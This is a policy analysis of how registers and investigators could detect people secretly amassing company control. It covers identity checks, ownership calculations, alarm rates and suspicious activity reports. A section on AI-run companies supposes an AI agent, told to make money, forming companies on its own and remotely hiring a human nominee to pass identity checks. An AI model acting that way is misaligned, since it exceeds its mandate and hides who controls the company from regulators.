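Enforcement so far has mostly consisted of sending letters. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) found through a freedom of information request that Companies House had sent 983,000 of them by May 2026. In September the government's Insolvency Service won its first convictions for these offences, when a London court fined three directors. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) lists fines of £80, £166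 and £307, plus costs. One of the three had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague carry on as a director. Fines this small would hardly deter someone buying haulage companies, though Olsen would probably make sure her nominees complied.

The checks may be catching cruder frauds. A UK company can't file its confirmation statement until every director has verified their identity. *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, an analysis by the share-management software company Shareflo, counted 52,397 companies that were well overdue on 1 September 2026 and had not been similarly late a year before. By 19 September, 13,401 of them had filed. Of the remaining 38,996, 33,675 had at least one director with no sign of having verified anywhere. The number of companies between one and twelve months late had risen by 138.5% in a year. Transport and storage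 was among the sectors overrepresented in the unresolved cases.

Shareflo suggests that many of these directors can't prove who they are, but acknowledges that the data don't show that any particular company is fraudulent. A real director who lost interest in a failing café would look the same in the data as one who never existed. A list of companies that stopped filing when identity checks began would still be useful to investigators, although it wouldn't include Olsen's companies.

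So far, the checks also apply only to individuals, not to companies that serve as directors or appear on the register as owners (Macfarlanes' *Corporate law update*, 2025). The law provides for a company listed as an owner to name a verified individual as its officer, and the government intends to ban most corporate directors, but in October 2025 neither change had a date. If Quill Holdings were a British company, Ferris Freight could list Quill as its owner and leave it to Quill's own filing to show who is behind Quill.

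### Forged people and machine-made red flags

Olsen would not need real people as nominees if she could invent them. Open Ownership's *Predictions and facts* warns that generative AI has made fraudulent documents significantly easier to produce and might even get past facial recognition. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), published in the anti-money-laundering magazine ACAMS Today, Knobel considers the risk greatest where a person can set up a company and open its bank account entirely online. Knobel notes that EU countries must allow online formation at least for private limited companies. In Estonia, forming a company online can take less than two hours. Knobel would suspend remote formation until someone finds a reliable way to tell real applicants from AI-generated ones.

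Neither Open Ownership nor Knobel counts how many AI-made identities have got past a registrar, and any such count would miss good forgeries. The Shareflo figures are weak evidence that faking a person still takes some effort, because if it were trivial, fewer companies with invented directors would be stuck. The evidence is weak because many of the people behind those directors may never have tried. Registrars have also started to share information about fraud. Liang (2026), in *Companies House gains access to UK’s National Fraud Database*, reports that Companies House joined the database in September. This should help with identities that fraudsters have used before, but probably much less with a new face and a new name.

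Open Ownership suggests that registrars could require people to show their documents in person, perhaps to an authorised agent. That would make forgery harder, but it would burden honest companies. It would also make the register depend more on agents, and the British study suggests that some of them need closer supervision first.

AI could also help registrars decide which filings to check first. Open Ownership describes how a registrar could train a machine learning model on declarations that staff had previously found suspicious. The model would rank new filings, staff would review the highest-ranked ones, and their verdicts would be used to improve the model. A registrar with 5.5 million companies that could review 10,000 filings a year would see fewer than one in 500, so it would matter a great deal which ones it reviewed. To use such a model, a registrar needs well-structured data and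 a record of whether reviewers agreed with each flag.

Open Ownership presents the idea as something to test in small experiments, and reports no results. The nearest thing to a working example is the risk scoring in the British study, which showed that delegated checks on foreign owners were concentrated among the riskiest agents. A model trained on past suspicions would probably be good at finding more companies like the mini umbrella companies, which had matching postcodes and names. It might be poor at finding owners like Olsen, because nobody has caught enough of them to train it. A registrar would also have to review some randomly chosen filings, or the model would learn only about the kinds of fraud it already flags.

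### Four ways AI could set up or run a company

If AI takes over a company's decisions as well as its paperwork, it may also become unclear who the owner is. In a 2025 article for Tax Justice Network, Knobel set out four cases with increasing AI involvement. Who counts as the owner depends partly on the test used. Under a control test, the owner is the person who can determine what the company does, and under a benefit test, it is the person who gains from the company, especially financially. Colombia already counts benefits such as a right to dividends, and Tax Justice Network wants other countries to do so too.

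| Case | Beneficial owner under a control test | Beneficial owner under a benefit test |
|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI to forge an identity and registers a company under it | The person behind the forgery | The same person |
| A person controls companies that AI designs and registers automatically | The person, until they hand over control | The person, until somebody else takes the profits |
| A person registers a company and leaves every decision to AI | Possibly nobody, unless the person can overrule the AI | Whoever receives the profits, probably the founder |
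| AI registers a company and runs it with no human involvement | Nobody | Anyone the money reaches, or nobody if the company keeps it |

The forged identity is the easiest case to resolve in principle. Olsen still controls Ferris Freight and takes its profits, so she is the owner on either test, and the difficulty is finding her. Knobel compares the forged person to a nominee. The forgery is better for Olsen because an invented accountant can't talk to a journalist or run off with the shares, but worse because he can't turn up at a police station with his passport, as a real nominee such as Adair can.

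Automatic registration changes the number of companies more than the principle. Knobel compares it to the long-standing trade in shelf companies, which people form in advance to sell later, and would regulate it in the same way. If Olsen had AI register 200 companies this month, she would own all of them. If she then sold one, the buyer would become its owner, and the register would be wrong until someone updated it.

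A declared owner is harder to check when a company's founder leaves every decision to AI. Knobel argues that someone who programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another still controls it, because the program only follows instructions. But some AI acts with substantial autonomy, in ways that its developers can't always predict or control. A founder with no technical knowledge who only paid for such a system might have no real influence over what the company does, and so could not reasonably count as its owner on the basis of control.

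In practice this gap is probably narrow, because most definitions cover ownership as well as control. A founder who holds all the shares is the beneficial owner even if they take no part in running the company, and Knobel accepts that the law may take this approach. Few founders would be powerless anyway. Anyone who can replace the AI, change its instructions or sell the company can determine what it does, even if they seldom do. The AI-run cafés described earlier operated autonomously from day to day, but Andon Labs could have closed them.

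When AI sets up a company itself, there may be no human founder. Knobel imagines a person asking an AI system to make money and the system deciding to form companies. In an ACAMS Today example, an AI agent told to design the most appealing shoe starts selling shoes to find out whether it has succeeded. The person who gave the instruction may hold no shares and know nothing about the company. A test based on who controls the company would identify nobody, though someone who can still stop the agent arguably has some control over what it does. A test based on who benefits would identify whoever receives the money from the shoes.

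An agent in this position might also remotely hire a human nominee to register the company in person. The nominee would pass an identity check while controlling nothing. Knobel wants the definition of a beneficial owner to include any human who benefits in some way. Taken literally, that would include the nominee, who is paid a fee. A benefit test would need a minimum benefit, or a way to tell a payment for services from a share of the profits.

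The benefit test can also fail as an early warning. Olsen wants power more than income. If she used all her companies' profits to buy more companies, there would be no dividends to trace for years, even as she steadily gained control. A control test would identify her correctly throughout that time.

### AI as a legal owner

AI can't be a beneficial owner, because only a natural person can be one, and at present it generally can't be a legal owner either. Shares must belong to a human being or to a legal person, such as a company. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) finds that the law treats AI systems almost without exception as tools. Some American states have passed bills to stop AI from becoming a legal person.

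According to Open Ownership, Wyoming recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, whose rules are written in computer code, as legal entities that may be "algorithmically managed". Few other places recognise them. An algorithm in Wyoming still can't hold shares itself, but the organisation it manages might. If a Wyoming organisation of this kind bought part of Ferris Freight, a British official would have to work out which humans, if any, controlled the algorithm.

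As Brensing recounts, Bayern argued in 2016 that an autonomous system could in theory set up an American limited liability company, because the law didn't explicitly require a human to do it. LoPucki replied in 2017 that such companies would help people evade responsibility and do illegal business, and called for reforms to prevent them. Brensing thinks later rules have partly dealt with this, including the duty to declare beneficial owners in the United States and the EU, although no country has legislated specifically against companies formed by algorithms. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies created in the United States, including Wyoming's, from the American duty.

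Britain, by contrast, has tightened its checks. When Knobel wrote about AI forming companies in August 2025, the main obstacle on the British form was a request for each initial shareholder's name and address, which AI could invent. Three months later, new companies also needed directors with verified identities. That comes close to Knobel's proposal that every company have at least one human liable for what it does, though Knobel would check again whenever the company changed hands.

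Brensing would let AI run operating companies, each with a fixed purpose, inside holding companies that humans control. The beneficial owners would be the people behind the holding company, as they are today, and a dishonest owner could still hide behind a nominee.

Open Ownership knew of no case in which AI owned and controlled a company without human involvement. Knobel suspects that some may already exist, with nobody checking. Such companies are outside the scope of this warning system, which is meant to find a person or group. A more likely problem is an owner who pretends that the AI is in charge. If Olsen told an official that software had bought her forty companies and that she had no say in what they did, the official could ask who pays for the software, who can change its instructions, and who can withdraw money from the bank accounts. Knobel makes a similar point about two companies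 that own each other, so that no human appears in the ownership chain. The man who set them up is still the owner, because he signs their contracts and manages their accounts.

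## Joining the records and calculating who controls what

Even if every declared owner were real, Olsen's forty companies would still appear as forty separate entries. To see them as one holding, an official has to work out which entries refer to her, connect them through the companies in between, and calculate what she owns and controls. The calculation methods are old and fairly simple, and most of the difficulty is in matching the entries.

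### Matching records to people

Deciding whether two records describe the same person or company is called entity resolution. It is easy if everyone has a unique number. Denmark's company register gives each person one, according to Open Ownership's *Understanding beneficial ownership data use*, so an analyst can list everything a person owns by sorting on that number. *BiRank vs PageRank* (2022), a study of tax risk, explains that Austria's company register numbers companies but identifies people only by name and address. Britain's public ownership data has no number for people either, so to measure how concentrated ownership is in a sector, the CMA has to compare names, dates of birth and nationalities, which is slow and less reliable. The personal codes from Britain's new identity checks should make matching easier for Companies House, at least for people who have verified their identity.

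Without a shared number, an analyst can miss a match and count one person as several. If the records list the same woman as Marta Olsen with 24 companies, M. Olsen with 10 and Marta Olsen-Vik with 6, no single name shows all 40 of her companies. In the British study of foreign property owners described earlier, 13 of the 100 apparently missing owners turned out to be missed matches.

A false match merges different people into one. Suppose 1,000 company owners share a common name and their births are spread evenly over 50 years. If a register publishes only the month and year of birth, there are 600 possible values, so each owner would share a name and birth month with about 1.7 others on average. If it published the full date, the average would fall to about 0.05. With only the month and year, an analyst who looked up one John Smith would often find the companies of two or three men and might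 conclude that one man controlled them all.

Stricter matching rules produce fewer false matches but miss more real ones. A sensible compromise is to run the analysis under both a strict and a loose rule, and have a person check any large holding that appears only under the loose one. Extra details such as nationality, address and phone number help reduce both kinds of error.

Analysts can also look for entries that resemble each other without naming the same person. In the mini umbrella company case, British investigators found many Filipino directors whose companies shared the same registered offices. Open Ownership reports that they then used the registrar's data to draw up a new list of suspect companies every month. They could do this only because they had the data in bulk. Transparency International France and the Anticorruption Data Collective had to spend several weeks going through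 five million web pages to connect French companies' owners to real estate.

### Building the network

The next step is to turn the matched records into a network. Each person or company is a node, and each shareholding is an arrow from the owner to the company, labelled with the percentage held and its start and end dates.

Most of the arrows in the network have to come from shareholder lists, where the analyst can legally see them, because an ownership declaration usually names only the person at the top of a chain and the company at the bottom. Few ownership registers collect the companies in between. The network should keep declared stakes separate from shareholdings. Olsen's declared 70% of Ferris Freight is the same 70% she holds through Quill, so an analyst who added the two would get 140%.

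Comparing shareholder lists with declarations is more useful than adding them together. An analyst can calculate from the shareholder lists who ought to appear in a declaration, then check who actually does. Argentina's tax authority does something similar. According to Open Ownership, it uses both kinds of record to list related companies, then checks the list against what the companies report about themselves.

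Control that doesn't come from shares needs its own arrow. Knobel's *Beneficial ownership definitions* describes how foreign investors get around China's limits on foreign ownership in industries such as internet platforms. Chinese citizens own the restricted company. A foreign-owned company lends it money, takes its assets as security, gets an option to buy it, holds a power of attorney to vote its shares, and charges fees that can absorb all its profits. The foreigners own no shares in the restricted company, but they have the votes and the income.

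Knobel would require people to register such contracts and powers of attorney, partly because this could reveal someone who owns no shares but has ties to very many companies. Until a government requires this, the analyst can add these arrows only when an investigation uncovers the contracts.

### Calculating the economic share

A person's economic share of a company is the fraction of its profits that would reach them if every company paid out everything it earned. The calculation multiplies the shareholdings along each ownership chain and adds up the results, as in the EU regulation.

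Suppose Olsen wants to control Tarn, a haulage company. She owns 51% of Holt, a holding company, which owns 51% each of Alder and Birch. Alder owns 26% of Tarn, and Birch owns another 25%. All four companies are invented.

Through Alder, Olsen's share of Tarn is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.26, or 6.8%. Through Birch it is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.25, or 6.5%. Together they come to 13.3%.

For a whole country, a computer does the same sum with a matrix, which is a table of numbers. Call it A. It has a row and a column for every person and company, and the entry in row i and column j is the fraction of j that i owns directly. Leaving out the row and column that contain only zeros, the table for this example is:

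| Owner | Holt | Alder | Birch | Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holt | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Alder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Birch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Multiplying A by itself gives A², which contains every holding that passes through exactly one company in between. A³ contains those that pass through two, and so on. The total is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals A(I − A)⁻¹. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse, the equivalent of dividing. In the result, Olsen's row has 0.51 for Holt, 0.26 for Alder, 0.26 for Birch and 0.133 for Tarn.

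The formula also handles companies that own parts of each other. Suppose Olsen owns 60% of a company, a second company owns the other 40%, and the first company owns 20% of the second. Some of the first company's profit goes to the second company, back to the first, and then to Olsen, so her total share of that profit is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.4), or about 65%.

The matrix calculation fails when a group of companies wholly own each other, because then I − A has no inverse. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) assumes that this never happens, but Knobel gives an example in which two companies own each other, with no human in the chain. The software should list such groups for a person to look at, since someone probably created them deliberately.

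### Calculating control

Voting power doesn't shrink along a chain of companies the way economic ownership does. If Olsen has a majority at Holt, she decides how Holt votes all the shares it owns in other companies, including the part that belongs economically to Holt's other shareholders.

Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs*, a paper from researchers at the Bank of Italy and two universities, set out the usual rule. A person controls a company if they own more than 50% of it, or if the companies they already control own more than 50% of it, together with any shares the person holds directly. A computer applies the rule repeatedly until it finds no new companies:

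| Round | Companies Olsen already controls | Votes she commands | Newly controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 51% of Holt | Holt |
| 2 | Holt | 51% of Alder, 51% of Birch | Alder and Birch |
| 3 | Holt, Alder, Birch | 26% + 25% = 51% of Tarn | Tarn |
| 4 | All four | No others | None, so the calculation stops |

So Olsen controls 51% of Tarn's votes but is entitled to only 13.3% of its profits. Other people are entitled to 49% of Holt's profits and to most of the profits at every level below it.

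### How UK and EU rules would treat Tarn

Under a 25% test of economic ownership, Tarn would not have to declare Olsen. British law would still cover her, because it counts shares held through a chain of majority-owned companies as the person's own, without multiplying the percentages along the chain. She therefore counts as holding 51% of Tarn. If the companies in between are British, Tarn names the companies above it instead of Olsen, and an analyst would find her by following the filings up to Holt's.

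The EU regulation does multiply the stakes at each level, so Olsen would fail its ownership test with 13.3%. But she would pass its separate test for control, because she holds a majority at each level. Until July 2027, national laws apply. According to Knobel, the older EU definition covers anyone with more than 25% of the votes or the right to appoint most of the directors.

Honest companies can also misreport who controls them. Knobel complains that many countries' registers have in practice reduced "ownership or control" to a large enough shareholding. If Paul owns 30% of a company and Mary owns 70%, both would be registered under a 25% test, although Mary has all the control. Someone at Tarn who did the multiplication, got 13.3% and stopped there would leave out the person in charge.

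An analyst with only the British ownership register could not check that figure, because it gives each stake as a band. Olsen's stake in Holt and Holt's stake in Alder would each appear as 50% to 75%, and Alder's stake in Tarn as 25% to 50%. Olsen's economic share of Tarn through Alder alone could be anything from 6% to 28%.

### What one missing record does

Olsen's control of Tarn depends on five shareholdings. The table shows what the same calculations would give if one shareholding were missing from the data, either because nobody filed it or because the analyst failed to match a name.

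| Missing record | Companies she appears to control | Her apparent votes in Tarn | Her apparent economic share of Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Holt, Alder, Birch, Tarn | 51% | 13.3% |
| Olsen's stake in Holt | None | 0% | 0% |
| Holt's stake in Alder | Holt, Birch | 25% | 6.5% |
| Holt's stake in Birch | Holt, Alder | 26% | 6.8% |
| Alder's stake in Tarn | Holt, Alder, Birch | 25% | 6.5% |
| Birch's stake in Tarn | Holt, Alder, Birch | 26% | 6.8% |

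Losing any one of the five records hides Olsen's control of Tarn, and losing the record of her stake at the top hides all of her control. If each record had a 90% chance of being present and correctly matched, independently of the others, the chance of having all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. Missing records affect a count of companies much less. If Olsen owned forty companies directly and the analyst found 90% of the records, about 36 would appear under her name.

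To allow for missing records, Bellomarini and colleagues propose a "cautious" check that assumes every unrecorded share belongs to the person under suspicion. For Tarn with Birch's stake missing, this check would assign the unexplained 74% to Olsen and flag her. It would also flag anyone else with a small holding in a company whose records are poor, so it seems best to use it only for a few important companies.

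Another approach is to fill the gaps in several ways and see whether the answer changes. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Italian energy company Enel. The Italian state holds 23.6% of Enel, and more than half of the shares are spread among investors whom the data do not identify. When the researchers left out the missing shares, their measure gave the state 100% of the control. When they divided the missing shares equally among the known private investors, those investors together had more control than the state.

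They also studied the bank UniCredit, where a single missing record changed who seemed to be in charge. One of their measures assigned an average of about 64% of control to a private investment firm with only 3.4% of the shares. The firm doesn't disclose its shareholders, so the calculation stopped there and treated it as the ultimate owner. A second measure, which tracks control as it passes through intermediaries, traced most of that influence to another asset manager, a listed company in which the private firm is a large shareholder.

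The 64% is the share of computer simulations in which the firm's votes were decisive, and is not evidence that the firm runs the bank.

### Forty stakes of 24%

Suppose Olsen instead buys 24% of each of forty companies, five in each of eight sectors, in her own name and with no other kind of control. As in the earlier example of fifty 20% stakes, no company has to declare her under a 25% ownership test.

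A shareholder register would list her forty times, and an analyst who sorted it by owner would see the pattern immediately. If each stake gives her material influence, the number of hidden organisations, H, is 40 when officials have only the ownership register and zero when they also have the shareholder register.

The analyst also needs to know how widely the companies are spread. Counting sectors is too crude, because somebody with 33 hauliers and one company in each of seven other sectors has eight sectors too. A better measure is

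B = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where n is the number of sectors and each p is the fraction of the person's companies in one of them. The sum in brackets is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, include in their review of ways to measure power. B can be read as the number of equally important sectors that would give the same spread.

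Olsen has five companies in each of the eight sectors, so every p is 1/8. The squares of p sum to 8 × 1/64, or 1/8, so B is 8. For the person with 33 hauliers, B is about 1.5.

Weighting the companies by turnover or staff would be better where the data allow. If one of Olsen's forty companies accounted for half their combined turnover and the rest were equal in size, her B would drop from 8 to 3. B helps an analyst distinguish somebody building up a haulage business from somebody acquiring a little of everything, but a high B is not suspicious in itself, since a cautious investor would have one too.

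Whether Olsen's 24% gives her any power depends on the other shareholders. If one of them owns 51%, that person can outvote her every time. But if the other 76% belongs to 76 people with 1% each, she has a majority of the votes cast whenever fewer than 24 of them vote. If the holders of a tenth of the shares didn't vote, she could also block a decision that needs three quarters of the votes cast, because her 24% would then be nearly 27% of the votes.

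The repeated majority rule captures none of this, and the alternatives give very different results. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each shareholder would turn a coalition into a majority if shareholders joined it in random order. With 76 small shareholders, Olsen does so in 24 of the 77 positions she could occupy, or 31%. Vitali and colleagues tried a rule that divides the square of each stake by the sum of all the squares, which gives her 88% of the control in the same company. It also gives her 18% when somebody else has 51% and the remaining 25 shareholders have 1% each, although she then has no power.

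For an early warning I would not trust any single one of these numbers much.

The majority rule is the best place to start, because an official can explain the result to a judge or the owner. Officials could then use the Shapley–Shubik index to find large minority stakes in companies whose full shareholder lists are available.

Olsen could make the pattern harder to see by holding each stake through a different shell company, so that the shareholder register showed forty unrelated names. Joining the two registers would still show that she owned all forty stakes if each shell had truthfully declared her as its owner, but not if each had named a different nominee.

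### Network studies of corporate control

Researchers have run calculations like these on millions of companies, mostly to identify the largest owners. In the best-known study, Vitali and colleagues used 2007 data from Orbis, a commercial database, covering about 37 million people and companies and 13 million ownership links. They picked out 43,060 transnational corporations and followed every chain of ownership leading to or from them, which gave a network of about 600,000 nodes and a million links.

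"The Network of Global Corporate Control" reports that 737 shareholders, or 0.6% of all shareholders in the study, held 80% of the control over transnational corporations, measured by revenue. This counts anyone with more than 50% of a company's shares as controlling it, but two other rules gave similar concentrations. Just 147 of the corporations held nearly 40% of the control. They belonged to a densely connected core of about 1,300 companies, three quarters of which were financial firms. The researchers called the top holders in the core a "super-entity", but acknowledged that no study had shown it acting as a bloc. Some economists argue that financial firms generally don't buy shares to control companies, though the researchers cite evidence that some do.

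The method of calculation affects which shareholders appear to hold the most control. Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, analysed 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders as of 2016, using a method that accounts for how scattered votes can combine into control. They found that governments held more control, and financial institutions less, than earlier work using the conventional method had shown. *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (2023), by the same researchers, extends the method to measure the influence of shareholders in the middle of an ownership chain. This matters for a warning system because a lawyer or holding company that passes on control for many owners might be easier to spot than the owners themselves.

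None of these studies was designed to find someone like Olsen. They weight companies by size or rank the most powerful shareholders, so forty small hauliers and shops would barely affect the results. They also assume the recorded owners are the real ones. They do show that the calculations work on tens of millions of records, if somebody has already collected and matched them.

### Company graphs at a central bank

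The Bank of Italy's work is closer to what a warning system needs, because it covers small private companies. Bellomarini and colleagues used the Italian Chambers of Commerce's records as of 2018 to build a network of about 7 million nodes, two thirds of them people, with 6.25 million shareholdings. They left out a small number of companies that they could not identify or that lacked important details.

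More than 1.5 million of the nodes belonged to a single connected web, so a link to a suspicious company means very little by itself. When the researchers kept only links of more than 50%, they found 283,281 groups averaging 2.8 companies each. The largest had 21,436 companies with 1,041 different activity codes. An analyst would have to find out whether a group that size belongs to the state or comes from a data error before worrying about it. The calculation took about two hours on one rented cloud computer with eight processor cores, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop a government from doing this.

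The paper also proposes ways to check whether a purchase would give a foreign company control of a strategic Italian one. The government can block such purchases under its "golden power". In one example, a foreign company buys 51% of a firm that owns 20% of the strategic company, which does not give it control. It then wants to buy 90% of another firm, which owns 31% of the strategic company. This second purchase would bring its share of the votes to 51%, so the government should consider blocking it. Whichever purchase came second would give the foreign company control, so an official who looked at each deal separately would approve both.

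A variant of the check treats several buyers as one, in case they are secretly cooperating. The government must choose which buyers to group, so it first needs some reason to suspect them. In 2020 the checks were still proposals, and the researchers planned to turn them into working tools.

### Denmark's link to suspicious activity reports

Denmark has gone further than most countries in joining ownership data to other records. Its financial intelligence unit, Hvidvasksekretariatet, built a system that connects the company register to its database of suspicious activity reports, according to U4. The unit receives too many of these reports to compare by hand. It received 81,106 in 2023, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2023*, and more than 70,000 in 2024, according to Boyd (2025) in *Denmark needs to do better on AML*.

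The system uses community detection, a family of methods that search a network for clusters whose members have more links to each other than to everyone else. Suppose three banks file reports, one on Ferris Freight, one on a cleaning company and one on a software firm. Each report might look minor by itself, but if the register shows that the companies share an owner or a director, the software can put them in one cluster, and the unit can read the reports together. Nobody seems to have published how many cases the system has found or how many of its clusters turned out to be innocent.

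Denmark started with an advantage because its company register gives each person a unique number and lets users download the data in bulk. Open Ownership reports that the Danish company registrar and tax agency have used ownership data to build a model that flags companies at higher risk of VAT fraud.

The Danish system is weak for early warning because it starts from suspicious activity reports, which lawfully bought and well-run companies like Olsen's would be unlikely to prompt. Somebody could find her without any reports by using the register half of the system, but only if they searched it for people with many companies in many sectors.

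Ownership chains that leave the country are hard to trace even in Denmark. Open Ownership's *Use and impact of public beneficial ownership registers* describes an investigation by journalists into DBO Real Estate, a Danish property company. They found that its Danish owners had transferred it to a Luxembourg company, but could not establish who was behind that company. The Danish authorities reviewed the documents and decided that the ownership was so uncertain that the group should be dissolved. It later went bankrupt. Tenants had told the journalists about two men involved in the company's day-to-day running. Both were convicted fraudsters, and neither held an official position, so joining the registers would not have revealed their names.

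## Setting the alarm and deciding who answers it

An analyst who has joined the records still has to decide which patterns are worth an official's time. A more sensitive alarm would catch more people like Olsen but also flag more innocent people. Nobody has measured the detection rate or the false alarm rate for hidden accumulation, so the figures here combine the earlier loss estimates with guesses.

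### The detection rate

Olsen's forty companies lead to a response only if five things happen. A register must cover the companies, the filings must truthfully name her, an analyst must join the filings, the software must flag the result, and someone must act on the flag. Multiplying the chances of the first four gives the detection rate, and multiplying that rate by the chance of the fifth gives the share of real cases that get a response.

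| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A register covers the holding | 20% | 88% | 99% |
| The filing truthfully names the owner | 6% | 63% | 90% |
| The analyst joins the records | 59% | 75% | 90% |
| The software flags the pattern | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 0.4% | 29% | 72% |
| Someone acts on the flag | 4% | 20% | 50% |
| Real cases that get a response | 0.01% | 6% | 36% |

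The first two rows come from the table of losses. Coverage combines missing filings and stakes below the threshold, and truthful naming combines filings that name nobody and filings that name false owners. For joining, the low value is the chance of finding all five records in the Tarn example, and the high value is the chance of finding any one of them. The low value for acting comes from a survey of American banks described below. The other values are guesses.

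A detection rate between 0.4% and 72% is not much use for planning, but the table shows where improvement would matter most. Moving a factor from its low value to its high value multiplies the detection rate by about 15 for truthful naming and 12 for acting on flags, but by less than 2 for better software. A government that can fund only one project should probably not choose better software.

The multiplication also assumes that every hidden owner faces similar odds. Suppose instead that half are careless and half are skilled. Careless owners have a 90% chance of getting through each of the first four steps, skilled owners have a 10% chance, and the system flags anyone who gets through all four. The average chance at each step is 50%, so multiplying gives a detection rate of 6%. But the system flags 66% of the careless owners and 0.01% of the skilled ones, so the true rate is 33% and almost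 everyone it finds is careless.

A skilled owner defeats several steps with one decision. Once Adair's name is on a filing, even perfect joining and software will never connect it to Olsen. The losses also cluster within each holding, because Olsen chooses one method and uses it for all 35 companies that she wants to hide. If filings went wrong at random instead, at the middle rates about 22 of her 40 companies would still appear under her name, which is plenty for an alarm. The alarm should therefore look for nominees as well as owners.

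Skilled owners would also adapt to any rule they knew about. If the alarm went off at ten companies, Olsen would put only nine companies in each name. Officials could keep the exact trigger secret and review some holdings at random, although secrecy would make it harder for a court to judge whether the system was fair.

### Too many false alarms

Suppose a country has a million ownership networks, each made up of a person and the companies connected to them, and ten belong to people hiding an accumulation of power. An alarm with a 30% detection rate, close to the middle estimate, and a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag three of those ten and about 1,000 innocent networks. About one flag in 330 would be real.

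If an official needed two days to review each flag, the thousand flags would take nine people a year. Most of these officials would probably learn to close files quickly, and would rush the three that mattered along with the rest.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 2.7 true flags and 10 false ones remain, so about one in five is real, which is a reasonable basis for an investigation. An independent check uses different evidence, such as bank payments that show Adair passing his dividends to Olsen. Counting companies again in the same register would keep most of the innocent people who have many companies.

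The second check would intrude on privacy, because officials would have to look at the payments of a thousand people, nearly all of them innocent. They could reduce the intrusion by starting with evidence they already hold, such as tax returns, and asking banks only about what that evidence left unresolved.

The figure of ten real cases is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With one real case, the two checks would leave an average of 0.27 true flags and still about 10 false ones.

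### Holders with an innocent explanation

Many of the false flags would fall on the same kinds of holder every year.

| Holder | Why the alarm would go off | What would explain the pattern | What should still count as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | Stakes in thousands of companies in every sector | A licensed manager, published holdings that match the index | Stakes in private companies, or larger than the index requires |
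| Private equity firm | Control of many unrelated businesses through separate holding companies | Audited accounts that show many outside investors | One person behind most of the money |
| Family group | Relatives, trusts and companies that share addresses | A complete list of companies that agrees with tax records | Companies missing from the list |
| State fund | Government stakes across the economy | The law that created the fund, published accounts | Officials with private stakes in the same companies |
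| Company formation agent | Thousands of companies at one address | A licence, and a client list that its supervisor can inspect | Many clients with the same lender |

Exempting these holders would be easy, but Olsen could then hide her purchases by buying a small fund manager and making them through it.

Exempting particular companies would be safer. A private equity firm would explain the forty businesses it owns, and the software would subtract those forty from the firm's count while keeping the firm in the network. A forty-first would count as unexplained. The explanations would expire after a year or two, and officials would audit some at random. If such holders caused 900 of the thousand false flags in the first year, later years would bring only about a hundred, plus any new ones.

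### How suspicious activity reports perform

The closest existing alarm is the suspicious activity report, which governments receive in large numbers. American businesses filed 4.8 million in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Britain received 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Germany received 374,693 in 2025, 41% more than the year before, according to *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), an analysis of the official figures by the legal blog PayTechLaw. France received more than 211,000 in 2024, according to McLoone's *211K Suspicious Transaction Reports Filed In France In 2024* (2025).

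The Dutch total was far larger, at over 3 million in 2025, but FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) explains why such comparisons mislead. One bank may report a fraud of 100 payments as a single item while another reports it as 100. Fixed rules, such as one requiring a report of every credit card payment above €15,000, accounted for 60% of the Dutch reports, and 51% of the transactions had no direct link to the Netherlands.

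Few governments publish the share of reports that investigators follow up. The best figures come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 American banks by an organisation that represents them. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median share of reports that led to an inquiry from law enforcement was 4%. If that held for all of them, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. The banks have an interest in lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share of reports they use is probably higher than 4%.

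For early warning, it matters whether a report starts a case or adds to an existing one. At the criminal investigation branch of the IRS, the American tax agency, 88.6% of the cases opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject who appeared in at least one bank report of some kind. But only 11.7% of the branch's investigations began with such a report, and about 10% began with a suspicious activity report. In the Netherlands, 12,143 of the 15,068 case files that the intelligence unit passed on (81%) concerned people already under investigation. Another 17% came from the unit's own investigations, which were more complex and contained 41% of the suspicious transactions.

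So most known uses of the reports add detail to cases that investigators already have. But analysts can also find patterns that nobody asked about. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* describes large-scale, organised abuse of shell companies and straw owners (another name for nominees), which the unit discovered by analysing reports. That is encouraging for anyone hunting Olsen, although the abuse involved money laundering and tax fraud, which leave suspicious payments behind.

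Critics think the American system costs too much for what it finds. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if the data mainly help after police suspect someone, police should get a warrant for them. The comparison in the title is unfair because it sets every kind of report, three quarters of them routine notices of large cash transactions, against one agency's cases. Applying FinCEN's percentages to Anthony's estimate of 2,631 tax investigations gives about 308 that began with a report of any kind, and 275 that began with a suspicious activity report. But Anthony's broader argument, that the reports seldom reveal crimes nobody had noticed, fits the American and Dutch figures well.

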